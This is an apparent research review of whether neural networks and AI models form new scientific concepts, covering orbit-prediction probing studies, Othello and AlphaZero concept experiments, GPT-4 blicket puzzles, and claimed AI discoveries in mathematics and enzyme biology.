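The five formulas show only that the network's predictions did not follow a single law. They are not five theories of gravity that the network had learned, because a search of this kind always returns some formula. The search could find Newton's law when predictions followed it, and did so from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. The oracle was extremely crude. For each new case, it looked up the two training cases with the most similar states and used their forces. The researchers had chosen test cases that resembled the training cases, which helps a method like this, but the network was tested on the same cases. The network had a far more elaborate way of calculating than the oracle but lacked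 the right variables.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data presumably included many descriptions of Newton's law. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other 440 values. The instructions said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the values were forces. A physics student might have noticed that multiplying each value by the square of the planet's distance from the sun always gives the same number, but most of the models' answers were poor. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because it covered only five solar systems, the researchers could not retrain the models, and the models date from 2025 or earlier and more capable ones now exist.

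Networks may instead learn mainly the distinctions that help them predict, as an experiment with the board game Othello suggests. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million games, and the moves it predicted were legal 99.9 per cent of the time. They then tested how well retrained copies told different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The copies scored 0.63 when the two boards allowed different next moves, but only 0.46 when they allowed the same ones. Separating boards that allow the same moves does little to help a network predict the next move, just as separating temperature from the amount of gas did nothing to help the system in the litre-of-air example predict pressure.

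Even so, some of what the network had learned carried over to other tasks. After it was retrained to identify which colour had more tiles on the board, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a network that had never trained on games. Its partial picture of the board was more useful for a new task than the clerk's notebooks would be at a new port, so what a network learns can fall between a unified concept and a collection of shortcuts.

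### Whether the test damaged the network

Retraining changes a network, so it may destroy the thing the researchers are trying to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated it with a transformer of the same size, but left the network unchanged and read its internal numbers with a linear probe. This is a formula of the form

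estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h's are the network's internal numbers, and the weights w and the constant b are the same for every planet and every moment. A linear probe is too simple to work out gravity on its own. When Internò and colleagues applied one directly to the positions, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.45 with the true force. Applied to one of the network's deeper layers, the probe reached 0.91 across 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training. Full retraining, as in the 2025 experiment, gave a correlation of 0.05.

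They then ran symbolic regression on the probe's estimates. The resulting formula contained 1/r², plus an extra term that depended on the distance and the star's mass. This is much closer to Newton's law than cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), but that law multiplies 1/r² by both masses, and the probe's estimates were still off by about 25 per cent on average.

They think the force predictions collapsed because the retraining data were too narrow. Every star had the same mass, and the network came to rely more on constants such as mass and less on quantities that change along an orbit. The internal numbers that retraining changed most became less correlated with the planet's speed and distance, but the correlation fell by only about 0.15. That seems small for such a complete collapse, so there may be other causes.

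Retraining can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues tested networks trained to simulate a supernova, all of which had predicted the explosion badly. A linear probe for the gas's energy never reached a correlation above about 0.2, but after full retraining the correlation was 0.71. The retraining had taught the network the answer, so the higher correlation is little evidence of what it had learned before.

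These findings are good evidence that the orbit network contained more information about force than the 2025 test suggested. But Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that a probe may be able to predict many quantities from a network's internal numbers that the network itself never uses. Similarly, a statistician could estimate people's incomes from the postcodes a courier has memorised, even if the courier never thinks about income when delivering parcels. To show that a network uses force, researchers would have to change the encoded force and check that the predicted orbit changes to match.

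How much this matters depends on what people want from the network. The owner of the SmartVault only needs a true answer to her question, so a variable a probe can read would help her even if the network never used it. A scientist hoping to learn how the network predicts orbits needs the variables it uses.

### Kepler's variables or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the network rather than the test, starting with its inputs. The 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. It had to learn how the symbols were arranged in space, and learned this only roughly. The best linear reading of a symbol's position explained about 86 per cent of the variation, which is too little to calculate distances reliably. They therefore gave their networks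 the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but this let small errors build up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the forecasts much more stable.

The networks now predicted orbits well, but they had learned Kepler's variables instead of Newton's. They learned Newton's only when Liu and colleagues restricted how many past positions a network could use. The researchers used linear probes to look for force and for the quantities that define an ellipse, such as its length and width, and measured how much of the variation in each the probes explained (R², where 1 is perfect).

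| Past positions the network can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Long-range forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

We can see why two positions lead to force. If no force acted on a planet, it would move the same distance in each interval. A planet at 1.0 and then 1.2 along some line would next be at 1.4. If it actually arrives at 1.38, a force has pulled it back by 0.02. For short intervals Δt,

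next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

so with an interval of 0.2 the acceleration is −0.02/0.04, or −0.5. A network that sees only the last two positions can't predict the next one accurately without calculating something equivalent to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues think that this works better over long periods because noise in any one position has less effect on the fit.

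This result fits least well with the idea that better prediction brings deeper concepts. If the researchers had chosen the network that predicted best, they would have chosen the Keplerian one. They picked two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only a position and a velocity. Researchers in a field without a known law couldn't make that choice the same way, and judging networks by how well they predict, as researchers usually do, would lead them away from the deeper theory.

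Newton's variables may not be better for every purpose, however. If an asteroid knocked the planet onto a new path, the network that calculates force would need only two positions from after the collision. The network that continues an ellipse would make errors for a while, because most of the positions in its input would come from the old orbit. But if the planet orbited a star twice as heavy, the network that calculates force would go wrong immediately, because all of Liu and colleagues' orbits had a star of the same mass and two positions are not enough to show that the star is heavier. A longer record of the orbit would contain the missing information, though a network trained with only one kind of star might not use it. Liu and colleagues speculate that mechanistic models like Newton's will generalise best to situations unlike the training data.

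### Teaching the physics directly

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, built more of the physics into training. One of their networks had to report a planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. For a planet of mass m, with position (x, y) relative to a very heavy star and velocity (vₓ, vᵧ), this is roughly

m(x vᵧ − y vₓ)

This quantity stays constant throughout the orbit, which is why planets move faster when they are closer to their star. The researchers ignored the extra output after training. The network forecast positions more accurately than an ordinary network in all five training runs. Its mean squared error across the runs was 0.14, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary network, in units of the squared distance from the Earth to the Sun.

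Some of this improvement may have come from extra information rather than from the concept. Calculating angular momentum requires velocities and masses, which the ordinary network did not receive. When Christou and colleagues gave velocities and masses to both networks, the errors were 0.14 and 0.23, and the network that had learned angular momentum did better in only three of the five comparisons.

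Their results also show that more accurate forecasts can be less physically consistent. In their original comparison, the network that predicted positions most accurately had a component that calculated the bodies' relative positions and velocities, which cut the error from 0.20 to 0.06. Real orbits conserve angular momentum exactly. In this network's forecasts, however, angular momentum drifted further from its starting value than in the less accurate network's forecasts, by 0.61 compared with 0.45 on the researchers' scale.

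Christou and colleagues then tried a version of the force test. They had trained their most successful network to predict how its own internal description of a planet would change as the planet moved. After they retrained it on 25 true forces per orbit, the average cosine of the angle between its predicted forces and the true ones was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary network. Perfect agreement would score 1, and predictions that were all 57 degrees off would score 0.54. The result comes from a single pretraining run, and the researchers did not recover a force law.

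### Variables that nobody supplied

All of these replies relied on people who already knew Newtonian physics. Internò and colleagues knew to look for force, Liu and colleagues knew how much history to remove, and Christou and colleagues supplied the correct values of angular momentum. The replies show that a network can contain a good concept that people already have. There is less evidence on whether training for prediction can produce a good concept that people lack.

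An early attempt, *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), aimed to work out from video alone how many variables a physical system has and what they are. One of its examples was the double pendulum, a pendulum hanging from the end of another. Four numbers describe its state at any moment: the angles of the two arms and the speeds at which those angles are changing. A video frame contains many thousands of pixels, so a program that compressed it to about four numbers without being told any physics would have found a very compact description.

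But there are many ways to choose the four numbers. If the arms are at 30 and 10 degrees, a program could store their sum and difference, 40 and 20, and lose no information. It could also store far more complicated mixtures of angles and speeds that predict the motion equally well and have no name in physics. A compact set of variables can therefore pass the tests for a useful ontology and still be unintelligible to people. In this case people could eventually match the program's variables to their own, because they already knew the correct four.

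*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) extended this approach from finding the variables to finding how they change over time. It tested the method on a mass on a spring, a single pendulum, real footage of a double pendulum, and a fluid flowing past a cylinder. The dynamics it found agreed closely with classical mechanics. For the fluid, three variables were enough to describe the state of the flow, in place of the velocity at every point. Fluid dynamicists already had models of this kind of flow with only a few variables, so the result is better evidence that the method works than that it can find something new. Three variables that describe the flow behind one cylinder also might not describe the flow behind a wing.

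Internò and colleagues extracted something slightly less familiar from a network that simulated the outer layers of a red supergiant, a huge, cool star whose gas is constantly churning. In a simple gas, the thermal energy in each unit of volume is 1.5 times the pressure P. They had already recovered almost exactly this rule, 1.48P, from a network trained on a simpler turbulent gas. For the star, symbolic regression gave

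energy ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv²

where ρ is the density of the gas and v is its speed towards or away from the star's centre. They interpret the second term as a correction for the energy of the moving gas, and note that it has the right units. Any multiple of ρv² has the right units, however, and the network was supposed to be estimating thermal energy, which doesn't include the energy of bulk motion. The term may simply reflect the fact that hot gas and fast gas tend to occur together in this star. It's more impressive that the formula kept tracking the energy in three phases of the star's evolution that were not in the training data. By the tests for a useful ontology, it is cheap to calculate and transfers to some new cases, but pressure, density and speed were all inputs to the network. Only the way of combining them was new.

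The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero are a better example of novelty, but chess has exact rules and anyone can check a concept by playing. Biology has no such rules, and researchers often have no equivalent of Newton's law to check the answers against.

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has learned a new concept. *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in science (Jedlička, 2026), describes it as having sophisticated abilities in modelling and designing DNA, RNA and proteins. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, have looked for biological concepts inside it. If they found an internal variable that switched on at the start of every known gene, the result would be striking for a model that had learned only from sequences, but it would be a rediscovery. A variable that switched on at thousands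 of stretches of DNA with no known function might be a new concept or reflect a quirk in how laboratories prepare their samples. To tell which, biologists would need evidence from outside the model, such as what changes when they delete some of those stretches in living cells.

Medical markers need a different check. In 2026, Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, and Prima Mente, which builds AI models for biology, used this approach to look for markers of Alzheimer's disease. If most of the blood samples from patients in a study came from one hospital and most of the healthy samples came from another, a network could separate them by how long each hospital stored its blood. The resulting marker would work well in that study but fail elsewhere. So outside groups need to test any such marker on patients from other hospitals, with its definition fixed in advance. A marker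 that passed would be useful for diagnosis even if it had no role in causing the disease. A company developing a treatment would need stronger evidence, because it has to know what happens when somebody intervenes.

### Discoveries that change a science

Jedlička reviewed AI's achievements across the sciences up to about mid-2026 and concluded that it had not yet produced a paradigm-changing discovery comparable to the greatest in the history of science. In his view, AI had done best on specific, existing problems within established research programmes. These successes include solutions to open problems in mathematics, and he rejects the strongest form of the claim that language models only recombine what they have read.

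The distinction between solving a problem and changing its terms is a good one. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far faster than laboratories can measure them, but it outputs the positions of atoms, which is how structural biologists already described proteins. Harder results have since been claimed for general AI models in mathematics, but a proof can also settle a famous question entirely in the terms in which people asked it. Such a result would count against Jedlička's conclusion only if it introduced a concept that mathematicians then used to solve other problems.

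His conclusion is weaker evidence about which concepts AI systems contain. Very few human scientists have changed a paradigm either, so AI's failure to do so doesn't show that it has no useful new concepts of a more modest kind. The standard also depends on people recognizing the discovery, which can be slow. Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and most biologists ignored them until 1900. As Jedlička points out, people might likewise dismiss an AI's discovery as implausible, or even as a hallucination, because it didn't fit their own concepts. A network can also use a concept without anyone announcing a discovery. If a drug company's model predicted side effects from a variable that nobody had noticed, the model could influence which medicines reached patients for years before a biologist identified the variable.

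## Whether general AI outdoes specialised science models at forming concepts

A drug company worried about unnoticed variables in a general model could use only specialised models. A program that predicts protein shapes has no information about regulators or shareholders, so its owners have little reason to fear that it will try to mislead them. If such tools could do everything science needs, people could choose the concepts, let the tools calculate with them, and do without strong general systems. This plan would be less attractive if only general models could form the best new concepts, and it would achieve less if specialised models formed unreadable concepts of their own.

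### Ontologies written by hand

For decades, programmers gave scientific programs their concepts directly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) starts its history with DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that combined chemists' knowledge with a search for the structure of unknown molecules. A later program, BACON, searched tables of measurements for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. Such a search can find Kepler's third law from each planet's distance from the Sun, a, and the length of its year, T. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as Earth and takes 1.881 years to go round, so a³ and T² are both about 3.54. For Jupiter, both are about 141. The ratio a³/T² is a new quantity, but people decided to compare planets and supplied the distances and years.

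Ross King's own Robot Scientists went further by doing experiments. The first, Adam, studied what yeast genes do. It stored background biology and rival hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart, ran them with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. For example, suppose yeast needs a certain enzyme to grow well, and either gene A or gene B makes it, with equal probability. A strain without gene A has a 90 per cent chance of growing poorly if A makes the enzyme, and a 10 per cent chance if B does. If the strain grows poorly, the probability that A makes the enzyme rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

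King describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. An overseer could read every hypothesis it considered, because biologists had supplied terms such as "gene" and "enzyme". For the same reason, Adam could not have proposed an explanation that needed a term missing from its logic. Other early programs, such as AM and EURISKO, tried to generate concepts as well as facts. But King still considers it unresolved how a machine can change its own representational language and invent concepts its designers did not specify.

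### Concepts built into a specialised model

The developers of a neural network make many decisions about its ontology, even though they don't write down its hypotheses. AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein, along with the sequences of related proteins, and keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. The network updates each pair's entry using the entries that link both amino acids to a third, because the distances between three points constrain one another. If A is 5 units from B and B is 5 units from C, A and C can't be more than 10 units apart. The developers built this geometry into the design so that the network wouldn't have to learn it during training.

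AlphaFold's developers also decided what the model could describe. AlphaFold 2 could not represent a strand of DNA or a drug molecule. AlphaFold 3 can, because its developers designed it to accept them. More training on proteins would not have given the older model this ability. King makes the broader point that people usually choose such a predictor's problem, its fixed representation of inputs and outputs, its training data and its measure of success.

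But people choose only a narrow model's inputs and outputs. Training determines the variables in between, and a chemist might not recognise them, as with the models of matter that Edamadaka and colleagues compared. Using only narrow models would therefore limit what an AI's concepts are about, which is valuable, but would not guarantee that people could understand them.

### GPT-4 and the blicket machine

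A general model can describe a problem in terms that nobody fixed in advance, and write those terms down for later use. In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tested how much this helped GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

The team adapted a puzzle that psychologists had used with children, in which a machine lights up and plays music if at least one of the objects on it is a "blicket". The team replaced this word with an invented one in case GPT-4 remembered the puzzle. Each game had nine objects that differed in colour, material and shape, and three to eight of them were blickets, chosen at random. In most versions GPT-4 first saw four demonstrations, and in the last four versions it could then run up to ten tests of its own. It won a game only if it classified all nine objects correctly.

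| What GPT-4 had to work with | Games won out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a blind guess) | 0 |
| Four demonstrations | 0 |
| Four demonstrations and an instruction to rely on them | 0 |
| Demonstrations and tests, recorded only in the conversation | 0 |
| Demonstrations, tests and informal notes | 1 |
| Demonstrations, tests and structured notes in a format GPT-4 devised | 3 |
| Demonstrations, tests and structured notes in the best of those formats | 11 |

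The team concluded that notes helped and that more structure helped more. The increases from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 3 could easily be luck, but the increase from 3 to 11 probably wasn't. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between two sets of 25 games about one time in 40.

The puzzle also has a simple solution, which is to put the nine objects on the machine one at a time, leaving one test to spare. GPT-4 had to choose sensible tests and keep track of the results, but it didn't need a new concept because the team had already explained what blickets do. The most relevant result for concept formation is that GPT-4 itself devised the format it used to win 11 games. It could produce a good format for describing its evidence, but not reliably, and it did much better once the team had picked out the one that worked.

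GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. One member of the team later wrote that doing science autonomously seemed closer to general problem-solving than they had previously thought, and so was more likely to emerge from a powerful general model than from a narrow one. The same person thought science was still special in some way, because a new finding can discredit much of what a model learned in training or change how the model should interpret it. The blicket games didn't test how a model handles such a finding, since nothing GPT-4 could learn from the machine would have made it give up a concept.

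### Rivals and tools

General and specialised models are hard to compare directly, partly because they take different inputs. A weather model might start from a grid with a point every quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude, which is about a million points. Five quantities at 13 heights above each point make roughly 67 million numbers for a single moment. A specialised network can take them all in at once, while a language model would have to read them as text. A language model asked for a forecast will do better to run the weather model and report the result.

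A general model has done well against people in protein design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an experiment in which Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Adaptyv Bio, a company with an automated laboratory, made and tested them. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, 26.7 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's designs worked when it designed for all 15 targets in one session, as did 22.6 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's. The rate rose to 35.1 per cent when each target had its own session, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical design campaign.

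Some of the targets came from public design contests, and in four of the six contests Claude had access to the other entries, though it was instructed not to use them. More importantly, Claude was compared with human designers, who often use specialised programs that an agent like Claude can also run. So the result is good evidence that a general model can organise a design project as well as an expert can, but it doesn't show that the model represents proteins better than a specialised one does.

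Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving AI agents for protein discovery and directed evolution*, argue for specialised agents because they consider general ones insufficient for complex projects in a scientific field. They report that VenusFactory2, a system of agents they built for protein research, did better than several well-known agents. They ran the comparison themselves, so an outside test would be more convincing. Even if the result holds up, it may only show that agents do better when people give them the right tools for proteins.

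Many of the most capable systems now combine the two kinds of model. ChemCrow, one of King's examples, connected a language model to specialist chemistry tools. Clinical Laboratory International describes Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, in which some agents search the literature and another interprets results such as RNA sequencing and proposes the next experiment. Human scientists divide the work in a similar way. The Innovative Genomics Institute reports that Jennifer Doudna's group combined structures from AlphaFold 2 with older software to find previously unidentified Cas13 enzymes, which belong to the CRISPR family of bacterial defence systems. Biologists usually search for relatives of a known protein by comparing sequences, but two proteins can keep similar shapes after their sequences have diverged.

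In that project, people had the idea of searching by shape, and AlphaFold supplied the shapes. When a general model runs the project, the idea may come from the model instead. Keeping AlphaFold's inputs and outputs human-readable then protects overseers less than it seems to, because the choice of what to look for and what to count as similar is made inside the general model.

### 722 mathematical manuscripts

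Two claims from autumn 2026 are test cases for whether general models have begun to frame problems in new terms as well as solve them.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased general model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group answers one problem, the published results cover about 9 per cent of the problems. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. An independent panel of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI said the release included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but the panel has not endorsed the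 results.

OpenAI found mistakes within a day. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and a company representative said that about half the results had been published without full verification. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but that counts only the problems OpenAI found almost immediately, so it doesn't show how many remain.

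OpenAI had also overstated a result in 2025, when a manager there announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. The evidence in the 2026 release is much stronger because many of its proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

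Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote it in Lean with a faulty definition that counted every odd number as prime, the proof would be trivial (100 = 1 + 99, and so on) and Lean would accept it. This is a small version of the vault owner's problem, since the proof is reliable only if the definition of "prime" in Lean matches what the mathematician means by it. That is easy to check for primes, but would be much harder for a statement that used concepts the AI had invented.

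Mathematics also illustrates the difference between answers and concepts. In 1824, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using ordinary arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later, Évariste Galois studied the ways of exchanging an equation's solutions that leave the relations between them unchanged. These exchanges form what mathematicians now call a group, and the group explains why roots are enough to solve x⁵ = 2 but not x⁵ − x = 1. Groups later became useful outside the study of equations, for example in classifying crystals.

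The 722 manuscripts, if they are correct, mostly resemble Abel's contribution, because people chose the problems and stated them in existing terms. Some of the proofs may contain ideas as useful as Galois's, but finding out will take time, because mathematicians have to understand an idea before they can use it elsewhere. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and these are abridged.

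At least one of the manuscripts is very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The simplest explanation is that the model writes badly, but new concepts can also make a proof hard to follow at first. Siméon Denis Poisson, who reviewed Galois's work for the Paris Academy, reported in 1831 that he could not understand it, and it was not published until 1846. If experts could rewrite the AI's proof in familiar terms without losing anything, the problem was probably only the writing.

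### A new family of enzymes

Anthropic's claim comes closer to framing, because nobody told the AI what kind of pattern to find. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports results from a research group the company set up to see whether general models could speed up biological discoveries. Anthropic asked Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, narrowed them down to about 3,500 candidates, and wrote detailed reports on 20.

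One agent read a stretch of viral DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T and noticed a short sequence repeating at regular intervals. It saw that this resembled CRISPR, whose DNA also contains regular repeats, then counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* notes that the instructions had not mentioned repeats. Anthropic called the combination of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene and the repeats ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases".

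The technical paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explains why an ordinary search might have missed this. Biologists use software that sorts sequences by features chosen beforehand, so it can't detect anomalies in others. The gaps between repeats are usually about 30 letters long in CRISPR, but 120 to 220 in ART, so a program looking only for CRISPR-length gaps would have missed the ART repeats. An expert reading the DNA might have noticed them, but no expert can read billions of sequences.

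The paper also traces the discovery to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. A specialised DNA model could contain similar signals, but a biologist would have to find and interpret them. Claude could connect the repeats with what it had read about CRISPR and describe the link in English. This is a good argument that general models have an advantage in recombining concepts, because making the connection requires both the DNA and the literature.

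How new the concept is depends on what we count. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had already described one of these enzymes, in a virus called MarsHill, and the DNA beside it. The new part was recognising the repeats, connecting them with the neighbouring gene, and treating all three as one family. "Enzyme", "gene" and "repeat" were old concepts, and "ART" groups them into a new one that a biologist can understand and apply.

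It is not yet clear whether ART is a useful concept. It already helps a little with prediction, because a biologist who finds two of the three parts in another virus now has a reason to look for the third. Anthropic's experiments also showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, as they do in CRISPR, but the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs. If it doesn't, ART may be little more than a name for three things that are often found together. Anthropic still described the system's function as unknown when it revised the announcement in late October.

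The claim that Claude made the discovery independently is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a biologist at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched research his group had already shared with Claude. According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, the biologist, Mestre, said his team had studied the system for four years without yet publishing, had used Anthropic's models regularly for the last three, and had given them important findings about the enzyme. He worried that this information might have helped to train later versions. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published description, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had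 no access to such records.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily settle this. Mestre raised the leak as a possibility without claiming proof, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer. His account makes the family more credible, because a group of people apparently recognised the same system before the announcement, but it weakens the evidence about Claude. The match would slightly support Wentworth's view that different minds settle on the same concepts if Claude reached the grouping on its own, but it would not be evidence about convergence if the idea came from the Copenhagen team's conversations.

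People using narrower tools have made similar discoveries. Scientists at the McGovern Institute and the Broad Institute, led by Feng Zhang, searched natural diversity with the help of a specialised protein language model and found the TIGR systems, which also contain regularly spaced repeats (McGovern Institute, 2025). They went further than the ART work has so far by showing that RNA guides these systems to particular places in DNA and that people can reprogram them to target any sequence. So finding a family of this kind doesn't require a general model, though one may be much faster because it can examine thousands of candidates in a day and choose which to pursue.

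Researchers could test framing more directly by planting artificial genomes with several kinds of pattern that no biologist had described, so that no paper or conversation could have given away the answer. Biologists would search the genomes with a specialised DNA model, and a general model would search them without help. If the general model found more of the patterns, and its descriptions predicted where more of them would appear in new genomes, that would show it can form useful categories without borrowing them from biologists.

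## Whether people can learn an AI's concepts

Biologists could understand ART as soon as they read about it, because its parts were familiar. A less familiar concept would need teaching, and people can learn a concept without fully understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making certain substances involved in pain and fever. Until then, they knew which complaints aspirin helped and could check whether a patient's fever fell, but they couldn't explain why the drug worked. Someone who learns a concept from an AI may be able to apply it without being able to explain it or check whether they have applied it correctly.

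### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

The most direct attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses those estimates to explore possible sequences of moves.

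The researchers represented a concept as a vector, or list of weights, one for each of the numbers that a layer of the network calculates for a position. To find one, they took a continuation that the search had chosen and compared it with continuations it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a vector v that met the condition

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the layer's numbers along the chosen line, z⁻ is its numbers along a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 in the chosen line and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 in the rejected one. A vector that ignored everything except the second number would score the two lines 0.9 and 0.3, so it would meet the condition. The real layers had 16,384 numbers each. Of all the vectors that met the conditions, the researchers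 took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to ignore most of the numbers.

To find ideas that AlphaZero had acquired late in training, the researchers used positions in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent of the points in a match between them.

Most of the vectors they found were useless, or stood for things players already knew. The researchers first kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For each concept, they collected positions in which its vector separated good play from bad. They trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Before training, this version chose the finished program's move in fewer than a fifth of them. It learned much more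 from these examples than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. With some concepts, it learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of examples as it would have from 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training.

They then removed concepts that human games already seemed to contain. They ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's own games through the network. In one layer, the numbers for AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. That removed another 27.1 per cent, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would have passed both tests. But the second test measures what people play, so it could miss ideas that grandmasters understand but rarely get the chance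 to use.

### Four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. Each tried to find the best move in puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations before attempting new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

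| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The paper reports a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, but its counts give a gain of 9. Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did no better on three and got worse on two.

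Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error estimates how far chance typically shifts the average. The reported figure looks too small, because if eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be about 0.3 or more. The average gain is probably still larger than chance alone would usually produce, but by a much narrower margin than reported.

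A bigger weakness is that the main text describes no control group of grandmasters. The researchers did include a comparison when they taught concepts to a network, by also training it on random positions to see how much of the improvement came from the particular concept. A player who got all 12 puzzles wrong and then saw 12 surprising solutions might have learned only to distrust the natural move. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that players this strong look for unobvious moves anyway. They could test it by showing a second group equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts.

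One of the puzzles illustrates what the players were trying to learn. A grandmaster moves a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further up the board, where Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The only difference is that the black pawn has moved forward, which leaves Black's king less protected. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. This sacrifice gives White the better position with the pawn on its new square, but it would lose if the pawn had not moved.

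In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Chess teachers warn against exposing the king like this. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, and could explain several points of AlphaZero's plan in this puzzle, such as which square the queen move denied to a black knight. Nobody could say exactly what this puzzle and the earlier one had in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but admit that this description may miss much of it.

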